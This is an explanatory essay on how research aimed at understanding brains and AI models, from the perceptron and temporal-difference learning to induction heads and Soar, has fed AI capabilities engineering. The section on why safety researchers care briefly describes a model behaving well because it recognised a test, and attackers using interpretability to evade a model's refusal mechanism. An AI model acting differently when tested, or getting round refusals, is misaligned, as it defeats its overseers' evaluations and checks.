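# How research aimed at understanding minds has been absorbed into AI capabilities engineering

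## What it means for research on minds to be absorbed into engineering

Some ideas in modern artificial intelligence came from people who were trying to understand minds rather than build them. Neuroscientists and psychologists have long studied how brains and minds produce behaviour, and a newer group of researchers now examines the insides of trained AI models to learn how they produce theirs. Engineers have used parts of this work to make AI systems perform better. People disagree about how much those parts mattered, and the disagreement has practical consequences for researchers who study AI models to make them safe.

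In one recent case, this absorption took less than ten months. In March 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described a small mechanism inside language models, the systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. When a word has already occurred in a text, this mechanism, called an induction head, finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. The paper presented the finding as a step towards reverse-engineering models for the sake of safety. That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) cited it as the basis for two test tasks and introduced H3, a new language model architecture designed to pass them.

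### Neural networks, transformers and interpretability

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights start out random and are set by training. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can do things that nobody programmed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and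 colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers have to design the training process but do not have to understand the mechanisms it produces, and almost never do. Engineers can therefore make a lot of progress without understanding, so a claim that understanding helped in a particular case needs evidence.

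The best-known language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, so the final vector is the starting one plus everything the layers have contributed. Each layer contains a small ordinary network that works on one token at a time, and attention heads that move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to that point, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of the two vectors, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. Then it averages the values with those weights and adds the result,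 after one more multiplication, to the token's own vector. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples them. H3 belongs to a rival family, the state space models, which instead carry a fixed-size memory forward through the text.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that a trained neural network uses to produce its outputs. Barez and colleagues say the analysis must engage with the network's internal parts and support causal claims. Causal claims require intervention, so researchers delete a component, overwrite its activity with activity recorded on a different input, or push its activity in a chosen direction, then observe the effect on the output.

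Induction heads are a good illustration because their mechanism is simple enough to state in full. It uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each token's vector a record of the token before it. The later head matches the current token against these records to find the position just after its previous occurrence, then copies the token at that position into the prediction. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Disabling the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text). For large models, they relied mainly on correlations, such as induction heads forming early in training just when in-context learning suddenly improves. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the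 claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

### Aims, uses and side effects

Research counts as understanding research if its stated aim is to explain how a mind or a model works, not to raise its performance. Capabilities engineering aims to make AI systems perform better, cost less to run or do more tasks. Absorption is the process by which the ideas, tools, people or funding of understanding research come to serve capabilities engineering.

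These definitions classify research by what researchers set out to do. Classifying it by its results would be hopeless because, as Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024), findings can apply far beyond what was studied. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws for everything on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that cover all life. But aims are hard to use too, because they are hard to know. When a reader of the post proposed defining alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by the researcher's goals, Ngo objected that nobody could then classify a stranger's paper without investigating the stranger. He could not say how much even Chris Olah, the corresponding author of the induction-head paper, was motivated by safety and how much by curiosity about neural networks. The reader answered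 that someone who purely wants to know how networks work is doing basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research.

Absorption is a difference between a paper's stated aim and a later use of the research, so tracing it doesn't require knowing the researchers' private motives. The stated aim usually appears on the first page. The boundary between understanding and engineering is sometimes unclear, however. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, including improved network design. Fu and colleagues announce progress on "understanding" why state space models lag behind attention, but the product is a better-performing model.

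A capability spillover is a gain in AI capability caused by research done for another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it a capabilities externality. They describe a researcher who wants to improve a model's score on a safety measure. The researcher could raise only that score, or could make the model better in general, for example at reasoning, so that the safety score rises along with everything else. The second approach also produces a stronger model, whose overall effect on safety is unclear.

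Spillover and absorption often go together, but either can occur alone. Engineers may absorb an idea that yields no capability gain, and a safety project may raise capability without engineers borrowing anything from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, which also makes it more capable. They advise safety researchers to work instead on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

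### Three routes

Research on minds is most visibly absorbed into engineering when someone describes a mechanism and someone else builds a system around it, as with H3. The description need not be very formal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention, including its tendency to concentrate on a few tokens ("attention sinks"), with numerous fundamental improvements to models, and notes that such analyses can be ad hoc and rely heavily on intuition.

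Engineers can also adopt a research method without using its findings. For example, they can use readings of a model's internal states, originally taken for study, to train the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports early successes in using attention patterns to adjust the rewards a model receives during training and to decide which of its attempts to sample. The survey recommends "moving from passive understanding to active application". *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system with a library of 32 methods for investigating how models acquire, store and use knowledge. The system is meant to explain models, in deliberate contrast to work that only pursues performance, but its reported results include improved model capabilities in computer science and other fields. Engineers probably adopt methods more readily than ideas, since they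 can use a tool that measures something inside a model without caring why the measurement works.

Research can also be absorbed through people and money, without engineers borrowing any particular mechanism. A field can keep its name and methods while its members start working towards a different goal. Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the induction-head paper, worried about this in a comment for *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. He wanted a large field and accepted that it would include people who are excited about capabilities, but he would be sad if status went to those who push hardest on making models better. Another commenter thought prestige from capabilities researchers was worth little, because they would give most of it to whatever helped them accelerate. Employers matter too. Sharkey and colleagues credit industry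 with significant advances in interpretability, and add that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. People can also move in the opposite direction, as when a capabilities engineer takes up interpretability.

### Five questions for any claimed case

Saying that research aimed at understanding minds contributed to an AI system can mean that the builders had read a paper, or that the system would not exist without the research. Five questions help show how strong a claim the evidence supports.

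1. Did the builders cite the earlier work? This is the easiest thing to check. A citation establishes contact between two pieces of research and little more, since authors also cite work to motivate a design they already had. Nor does a missing citation prove much, because companies do not always explain where a design came from.

2. Is the borrowed mechanism the same one? Builders can keep a name or a metaphor and drop the mechanism. They can also borrow something other than a mechanism: the H3 team took test tasks from the study of induction heads, but describe the layer itself as "loosely inspired" by linear attention, an existing cheaper variant of attention.

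3. Does performance fall when the borrowed part is removed? Engineers can train or run the system with and without it. For an instrument the fair comparison is with the best method that does the same job and needs no view of the model's internals. If simple trial and error does as well, the understanding was decoration.

4. Did the gain survive at larger scale? Many tricks help a small model and then stop helping once engineers add data and computing power. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about H3, one commenter knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but of no real advance that had resulted, let alone one that had persisted with scaling. He blamed the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods with human insight built in. There are exceptions. The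 discussion names attention itself, and the connections that let each layer add to a vector instead of replacing it.

5. Would it have been found anyway? The counterfactual contribution of a piece of research is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect, and near-simultaneous discovery is the best of it. Two groups, for example, independently developed very similar methods for steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal activity. Take away either group's work and the technique would still have appeared at about the same time.

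The last question matters most for assigning credit or blame, and it is also the hardest. Hobbhahn and Chan judged in 2023 that work on interpreting particular networks had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened otherwise, and that most gains came from high-level insights combined with trial and error. The questions apply better to ideas and instruments than to people and money. One cannot remove a hired researcher from a finished model and measure the drop in performance, so evidence about the role of people and money has to come from sources such as job moves, funding and changes in what a field rewards.

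### Why safety researchers care

Safety researchers want to see inside models because behaviour can be misleading. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and its outputs alone would not reveal this. But knowledge good enough to find and correct such a problem may also be good enough to improve the model in other ways. Ngo gives several examples. Training on human feedback makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Techniques for catching a model's errors can help produce better training data. Interpretability lets people inspect what a model is computing, and also lets them get more capable behaviour out of it by steering its internal activity.

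Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", meaning that an attacker who learns which internal mechanism makes a model refuse dangerous requests can write requests that avoid triggering it. That danger comes from misuse of an existing model. Spillover instead makes the next model stronger, even when everyone involved means well, and whether this is harmful depends on what the stronger model does. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the effect of general capability on safety as mixed, since a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

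How worrying this is depends partly on whether new insights are easier to use for improving models or for aligning them. Some participants in the H3 discussion argued that improving models is easier and occupies far more people, so any new insight will mostly serve capabilities. One reply was that if there are already many ways to improve a model, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be worth a great deal. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, pointed out in his comment for Hobbhahn and Chan that most existing methods for making networks more interpretable reduce performance.

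Hobbhahn and Chan expect that the better a tool is for alignment, the more it will probably do for capabilities. If they are right, the small number of capability gains by 2023 is not very reassuring, because it may only mean that interpretability was still too far behind the best models to be much use for either purpose. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

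## Models of neurons and animal learning become learning machines, 1943–2012

Older cases of absorption are easier to judge than recent ones because engineers have had decades to keep or discard what they borrowed. Histories of AI usually give three accounts, each partly true: that trainable networks came from models of the neuron, that image-recognition networks came from recordings of cats' brains, and that programs that learn from reward came from experiments on conditioning.

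### Neurons as logic

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. A neuron in their model fires, all or nothing, when enough of its excitatory connections are active at nearly the same moment and no inhibitory connection is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, therefore computes "A and B" if it fires only when both are active, and "A or B" if one is enough. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build a network for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, and designed one that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot.

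Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wanted to advance psychology and psychiatry. They thought that a full description of the network of neurons would give psychology everything it could achieve, and that doctors could come to understand a diseased mind in terms of neurophysiology. They named no funder. An early engineering use of their idealised neurons had nothing to do with minds. In his 1945 report on the EDVAC, a computer for the US Army, John von Neumann used a version of them to describe the circuits.

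A network of this kind doesn't learn, because McCulloch and Pitts assumed that its structure never changes. They showed mathematically that a fixed network with loops could imitate a changing one, but warned that this didn't explain how learning actually happens. Later writers nevertheless made the paper a founding document of AI. The historian Tara Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, places it instead among early twentieth-century attempts to apply mathematics to the nervous system.

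### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, thought that logic was the wrong language for describing brains. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) objected that the existing logical models, including McCulloch and Pitts's, needed exact wiring and timing that no real nervous system has, and he did not believe that refining them would fix this. He started instead from connections that are largely random at birth and change with experience, a view he took from the psychologist Donald Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek and others. The perceptron is usually traced to the logical neuron, though Rosenblatt disagreed in principle with the logical approach. The paper appeared in *Psychological Review*, and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for the work.

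A simple perceptron has sensory units, which respond to points of light, association units, which each receive signals from a random set of sensory units, and a response unit. Only the connections from the association units to the response unit change. Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, defined several training procedures, and the one that lasted is error correction. In modern notation, the weight of association unit i changes by

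Δwᵢ = η (t − y) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, y is the response (0 or 1), t is the correct response, and η is a small step size. If the response is correct, the weights stay the same. If the perceptron outputs 0 for a picture that should get 1, the weight of every active unit rises by η, so the same picture produces a larger total next time.

In the preface, Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and separated his programme from engineering projects in pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, but he told inventors of such machines that they could freely apply his principles wherever they were useful. He also complained about newspapers that had announced a thinking Frankenstein monster. Yet Rosenblatt (1958) had himself promised, in his laboratory's magazine, a machine that would recognise its surroundings without any human training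 or control.

The mathematical work soon left out the brain. Rosenblatt and his collaborators had proved that error correction always finds correct weights if such weights exist, and others proved it again. *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963), a report the Navy also funded, proved it in about a page for a single threshold device with weighted inputs.

His proof flips the signs of the examples from one class, so that a correct answer always means a product with the weights above the threshold θ, and assumes that some weight vector u achieves this for every example. Training starts with the weights v at zero and adds an example to v whenever v gets that example wrong. Each addition raises the product of v and u by more than θ, so after n corrections the squared length of v is at least n²θ²/|u|². But v changes only when its product with the example is at most θ, so each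 correction adds at most 2θ + M to the squared length, where M is the largest squared length of any example. The lower bound grows like n² and the upper bound like n, so there can be at most (2θ + M)|u|²/θ² corrections. Novikoff restated the result in what he called "the private language of perceptron workers", as a fact about signals and associator units, but the proof itself uses only vectors.

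Some historians doubt that the brain was the main source for the perceptron. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), argues that the perceptron automated statistical techniques from psychological testing, in which Rosenblatt had trained. The paper's reliance on probability theory fits this argument, but Rosenblatt also drew on Hebb, whom he named as a source of inspiration for much of what he proposed.

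### Backpropagation and the theory of cognition

Novikoff's guarantee applies only if suitable weights exist, and for some easy tasks none do. In the exclusive-or task, the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a single threshold unit to do this, each weight would have to exceed the threshold, their sum would have to stay below it, and the threshold could not be negative. No numbers meet all three conditions. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron can represent any classification if its middle layer has one association unit for every possible picture, but he admitted that this was uneconomical. A retina of 20 by 20 on-off points would need 2⁴⁰⁰ of these units.

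A network needs far fewer units between its inputs and its output if those units are well chosen. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows that one of these hidden units is enough for exclusive-or. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with weight 1, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2. One active input gives the output unit a total of 1, which turns it on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had analysed the limits of perceptrons in a 1969 book and pointed out that no training rule for hidden units was as dependable as the perceptron's.

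Backpropagation became that rule in practice, although it lacks the guarantee. Each unit passes its weighted input, net, through a smooth function f. An output unit's error signal depends on how far it is from its target and on the slope f′ of the function at that point:

δ = (t − y) f′(net)

A hidden unit j has no target, so the procedure works out its share of the blame from the units k that it feeds:

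δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The weight from unit i to unit j then changes by η δⱼ xᵢ, where xᵢ is the output of unit i. The error signals pass backwards layer by layer, so one backward sweep gives the change for every weight in the network. The method required dropping McCulloch and Pitts's first assumption, that neurons are all-or-none, because the slope of an all-or-none unit is zero everywhere except at its threshold, where it is infinite. Rosenblatt's 1961 book already had a section on "back-propagating" error correction, but his units were all-or-none, and he argued that the corrections had to involve chance.

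The people who made the method famous wanted a theory of cognition. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that they had trained as cognitive psychologists and hoped primarily to reach others in that field, but that they also saw themselves as studying methods for artificial intelligence. Their group began meeting at the University of California, San Diego in January 1982 for a project they expected to take six months. It took four years, funded mainly by the System Development Foundation and, again, the Office of Naval Research. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by asking what makes people smarter than machines.

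*Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* (Rogers and McClelland, 2014) describes the findings that had made the group impatient with theories of thought as rule-following on symbols. People identify a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own, which is odd if the mind must finish processing the letters before it starts on the word. Irregular past tenses such as "kept" and "said" partly follow the regular pattern, so they don't fit well into a strict division between rules and memorised exceptions. A network in which many units influence one another at once can treat both findings as matters of degree.

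Backpropagation did not depend on any of this. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, to name the third term of statements like "Colin has aunt Jennifer". After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network got the other four right. Its weights showed that separate hidden units had come to represent a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had labelled these properties. Yet they wrote that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains", and hoped it would encourage a search for more plausible ones. Francis Crick, who had contributed to the group's second volume, also thought it unlikely that brains use backpropagation.

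The method could therefore remain useful even if the research programme that made it famous ended. Thomas and McClelland (2007) report that some theorists see such networks as merely implementing existing theories of cognition, some see them as replacing those theories, and others see them as a class of statistical models that can approximate functions. An engineer needs only the statistical view. Someone who wants to transcribe speech can ignore whether a network makes the same mistakes with verbs as a child, although this is essential to a psychologist. By 2014, Rogers and McClelland were asking what the success of deep networks in vision and speech, which built on key ideas from 1986, meant for cognitive science.

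This line of research does well on the first four of the five questions but poorly on the last. Later engineers cited the 1986 work constantly and kept its mechanism. Training the hidden layers makes a difference, because a network with random, fixed hidden units needs far more of them to do the same job. The gain has held at every increase in scale, and developers still train large language models by backpropagation. But backpropagation would almost certainly have arrived without this research. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that David Parker had derived a similar rule independently and that Yann Le Cun had studied a roughly similar one. Paul Werbos had proposed the idea for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970 as a way of tracking rounding errors, in work unrelated to minds. The psychologists mostly helped by drawing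 attention to the method, demonstrating it well and supplying people to work on it, such as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three founders of the San Diego project, who was still training networks this way in 2012.

### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wanted to know how the brain analyses what the eye sees. In work published between 1959 and 1962, with support from the US Public Health Service and the Air Force, they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them spots, bars and edges. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex, also preferred one angle but tolerated shifts in position. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions.

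Kunihiko Fukushima turned this suggestion into a machine in *Neocognitron* (1980). He worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, but his stated aim was to understand the brain. He argued that physiology alone seemed unlikely to reveal how brains recognise patterns, and that a model that could recognise them as people do would be a powerful clue. In his network, layers of "S-cells" detect features in small patches of the image, and layers of "C-cells" respond if a feature appears anywhere in a slightly larger patch. After several pairs of layers, the network can recognise a numeral in different positions. It learns without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells respond most strongly.

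LeCun's aim was practical. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, he and his colleagues (1989) used backpropagation to train a network of this general shape to read handwritten digits from postcodes on US mail. It misread 5% of the digits in the test set. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a much larger network, AlexNet, in a contest to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers soon switched to such networks.

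| Feature | Neocognitron, 1980 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit sees a small patch | Yes | Kept in the five convolutional layers |
| Same weights at every position | Yes | Kept |
| Detecting layers alternate with position-tolerant ones | Throughout | After three of the five convolutional layers |
| Learning | No labels; the strongest responders change | Labels and backpropagation |
| Separate inhibitory cells | Yes | Dropped |

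The weight sharing in the second row makes the network convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Hubel and Wiesel had not found weight sharing in the cortex, where cells at different positions have their own synapses and no known mechanism copies the strengths from one to another.

In 1989 LeCun ran something close to a removal test on 480 handwritten digits, 160 of which were used for testing. A network with one fully connected hidden layer classified 87% of the test digits correctly. A network with two hidden layers, in which each unit was connected to only a patch of the previous layer, reached 88.5%, a difference of two or three digits. Accuracy rose to 94% when the units in one of those layers also shared weights, and to 98.4% when the units in both did. Most of the gain therefore came from weight sharing, which had less biological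 support than the rest of the design.

AlexNet also used a more recent idea from neuroscience. Its designers made strongly active units dampen the units for other features at the same position, and compared this to inhibition between neighbouring neurons. This lowered the error rate by a little over one percentage point. Two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, at Oxford, found that the same step used more memory and time without improving their deeper networks, and designers soon stopped using it. They kept using small patches and shared weights for much longer, but in 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer with very little of this structure built in could match the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images. With less data, the convolutional networks still did better.

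LeCun and his colleagues clearly knew this earlier work, since they credited both Hubel and Wiesel and Fukushima in their 1998 survey of convolutional networks. They also noted that connecting units to local patches goes back to the perceptron, which dates from almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats. Rosenblatt proposed in 1958 that the inputs of some units should cluster around a point on the retina, because this helps to detect contours and seemed to agree with physiology. For weight sharing, LeCun's group cited an exercise from the 1985 report by Rumelhart and colleagues, in which a network had to tell a T from a C wherever it appeared. Speech researchers were sharing weights across time in the late 1980s for a practical reason too, since a sound can occur at any moment. Convolutional networks would probably have arrived without the cat recordings, but the recordings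 may have brought them forward, because Fukushima drew on them and had the whole layered design working years before engineers needed it.

### From conditioning to temporal-difference learning

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that pairing a signal with an event is not enough to make an animal learn the connection. He taught rats to press a lever for food and then paired signals with an electric shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so he could score each signal from 0.5 (no effect) down to 0 (the rat stops completely). Some rats received eight shocks, each with a light and a noise together, and later the light alone scored 0.05, almost stopping them. Other rats first received sixteen shocks with the noise alone and then the same eight with both signals. For them the light scored 0.45, because the noise had blocked learning about the light.

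Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale, proposed in 1972 that animals learn only when events surprise them. In their model each signal has an associative strength V, which changes on every trial by

ΔV = αβ (λ − ΣV)

The constants α and β set the speed of learning, λ is the strength the event can support, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

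If λ is 1 and αβ is 0.3, the error on the first trial with the noise alone is 1, and the noise gains 0.3 in strength. On the second trial the error is 0.7, so the noise gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. After sixteen trials its strength is 0.997. When the light is added, the error is only 0.003, so the light gains about 0.001 on its first trial and less than 0.002 over all eight. If the noise had reached exactly 1, the light would have gained nothing. For rats that start with both signals, the first error is 1 and each signal gains 0.3. The next error is 0.4, so each gains 0.12. After eight trials each has a strength of about 0.5, so the light is far stronger than in the first group, even though it has accompanied eight shocks in both.

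The formula has the same form as the perceptron's. It multiplies a step size by the difference between what happened and what the system predicted, and applies the result to whatever inputs were present. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, engineers at Stanford, had published almost exactly this rule for adaptive circuits in 1960, and Rumelhart and colleagues called it the delta rule and generalised it into backpropagation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in *Psychological Review* in 1981 that psychologists had arrived at a formula engineers were already using.

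Sutton had a degree in psychology, and the two were working at the University of Massachusetts on a project, with Air Force money, about networks of neuron-like elements that seek reward. They wanted to explain animal learning and also to build learning machines. Rescorla and Wagner had treated each trial as a single moment, and Sutton and Barto wanted a model that worked from moment to moment. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton set out the general method. In the form now standard for learning from reward, V(s) is a prediction of all future reward from situation s, and the error at time t is

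δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here r is the reward that arrives and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The learner then adds αδₜ to V(sₜ). It can learn before the final outcome is known because it uses its own next prediction as evidence.

Suppose the reward this time is food, and a noise that comes one step before a reward of 1 already has a value of 1. If a light accompanies the noise, the error when the reward arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the light is blocked as before. If the light instead comes one step before the noise, and γ is 0.9, the error when the noise starts is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though no reward has come. With α at 0.3, the light's value rises by 0.27 on the first trial and climbs towards 0.9 over later trials. Rescorla and Wagner's formula doesn't include the order of events within a trial, so it predicts blocking in both cases. In 1987, James Kehoe and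 colleagues found that rabbits did learn the earlier signal. The same mechanism explains why an animal can learn to value a signal that has only preceded another signal.

Sutton also compared ways of learning to predict at which end a random walk through five states would finish. When he presented the training walks repeatedly, learning from the next prediction gave the lowest error, and waiting for the final outcome, which amounts to Widrow and Hoff's rule, gave the highest. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM scaled up Sutton's method, combining it with backpropagation in TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. After 1.5 million games it played nearly as well as the best humans.

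A question about animals shaped the mathematics more directly in this line than in the other two, and the same people carried the mathematics into engineering. Even so, the psychology may not have been necessary. In 1959, Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM had already adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later positions, a precedent Sutton acknowledged. In 1977, Ian Witten published a rule for controlling machines that was equivalent to the simplest temporal-difference method.

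Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, while the animals received drops of juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing resembled Sutton and Barto's error. An unexpected drop worth 1 should give an error of +1, and the neurons responded with a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the error should move from the juice to the signal, and the burst moved in the same way. If the juice then failed to come, the error at that moment should be −1, and firing dipped below its usual rate. In 2001 Schultz and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with monkeys and found that dopamine neurons hardly responded to the blocked signal. TD-Gammon was already several years old in 1997, so the dopamine result cannot have helped to produce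 the algorithm, but it persuaded many people that the algorithm was important, and DeepMind later returned to it.

In this case researchers used an engineering method to explain a brain, and writers on both fields often describe such exchanges as helping each field improve the other. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, measured how far AI had spread in neuroscience. Among about 856,000 well-cited neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019, about 3% mentioned AI terms in the title or abstract, and the yearly share peaked at about 10%. The references in those papers shifted from biomedicine towards mathematics and computer science, and their authors became more isolated from other neuroscientists. The count relies on keywords and cannot measure what engineers took from neuroscience, but it suggests that the exchange took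 place through a small and rather separate group of people.

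## Theories of human thought become software for agents, 1956–2026

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to explain thinking without referring to neurons, unlike Rosenblatt, who modelled the mind from the neuron up. By 1956, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had created the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, and they offered it as a theory in psychology. They reasoned that if a machine can carry out each of the simple steps that solve a problem, nothing mysterious about problem solving is left to explain. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while working on logic exercises and compared the transcripts with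 the program's steps.

Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, describe Newell's career as the pursuit of one question, the nature of the human mind. After the first programs, he worked mainly on what stopped them from growing into a general theory, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). In his last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that a theory of only memory or only attention starts with a handicap, because a single mind produces all behaviour and every part affects the others. He wanted psychologists to build cognitive architectures, each a fixed set of memories and processing steps, run as software, that is meant to be the common structure behind all human thinking. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed since the early 1980s with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

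### One decision in Soar

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to build a tower of blocks. Soar keeps the robot's current situation in working memory and its skills in a long-term store of if-then rules.

1. Perception adds what the robot sees to working memory, as small facts such as "block 1 is on block 2".
2. Every rule whose conditions match these facts fires, all in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions, for example that a block less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, which are possible actions or steps of reasoning, and others judge the proposals. One might reject any move that takes a block off the finished part of the tower.
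3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure compares the judgements and selects one operator.
4. The rules for carrying out that operator fire and change working memory, perhaps by writing a command to the arm.
5. Soar sends the command, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose three moves are possible and no rule ranks them. The procedure in step 3 then can't choose between them, so Soar registers an impasse. (An impasse also occurs when no operator is proposed, or when the robot has selected an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out.) Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace where the robot goes through the same cycle to decide which move to pick. It can simulate each move and judge which result is closest to the goal. Once it has a preference, the tie is resolved and Soar deletes the substate. The tie also ends if someone takes away two of the blocks in the meantime.

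Soar also learns from the episode, by a process called chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which facts about the original situation mattered. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. If the positions of the blocks mattered and their colours didn't, the rule ignores colour. The next time the robot is in a similar situation, the rule fires in step 2 and no impasse occurs. Chunking works only if the reasoning in the substate would always give the same result, so Soar doesn't use it for choices that rest on numerical estimates of reward.

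### ACT-R and human response times

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, comes from the psychologist John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University. It also runs on if-then rules, but with much tighter limits. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which separate modules handle vision, the hands, memory and goals. The rules can read only what is in each module's buffer, which holds a single item. One rule fires at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. NASA and the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded Rosenblatt and the San Diego group, paid for the work.

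These limits let researchers test the theory with a stopwatch. Each item i in memory has an activation

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Bᵢ rises each time a person uses the item and decays in between. Wⱼ is the attention given to cue j, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from the cue to the item. Sⱼᵢ equals a constant minus the logarithm of the number of facts attached to that cue. The time to retrieve the item is F e^(−Aᵢ), where F is a scale factor.

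In a 1985 experiment, Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. The model divides attention equally among the three content words, so going from one sentence to three for both the hippie and the park lowers the activation by ⅔ × ln 3, or about 0.73, and makes retrieval take 2.1 times as long. Practice raises Bᵢ by about half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so four times as much practice halves the retrieval time. The predicted and measured times correlated at 0.986. Anderson and colleagues had to estimate F and a fixed time for reading and responding from these data, but neither affects the correlation, and the constant in the link strengths had worked in an earlier study.

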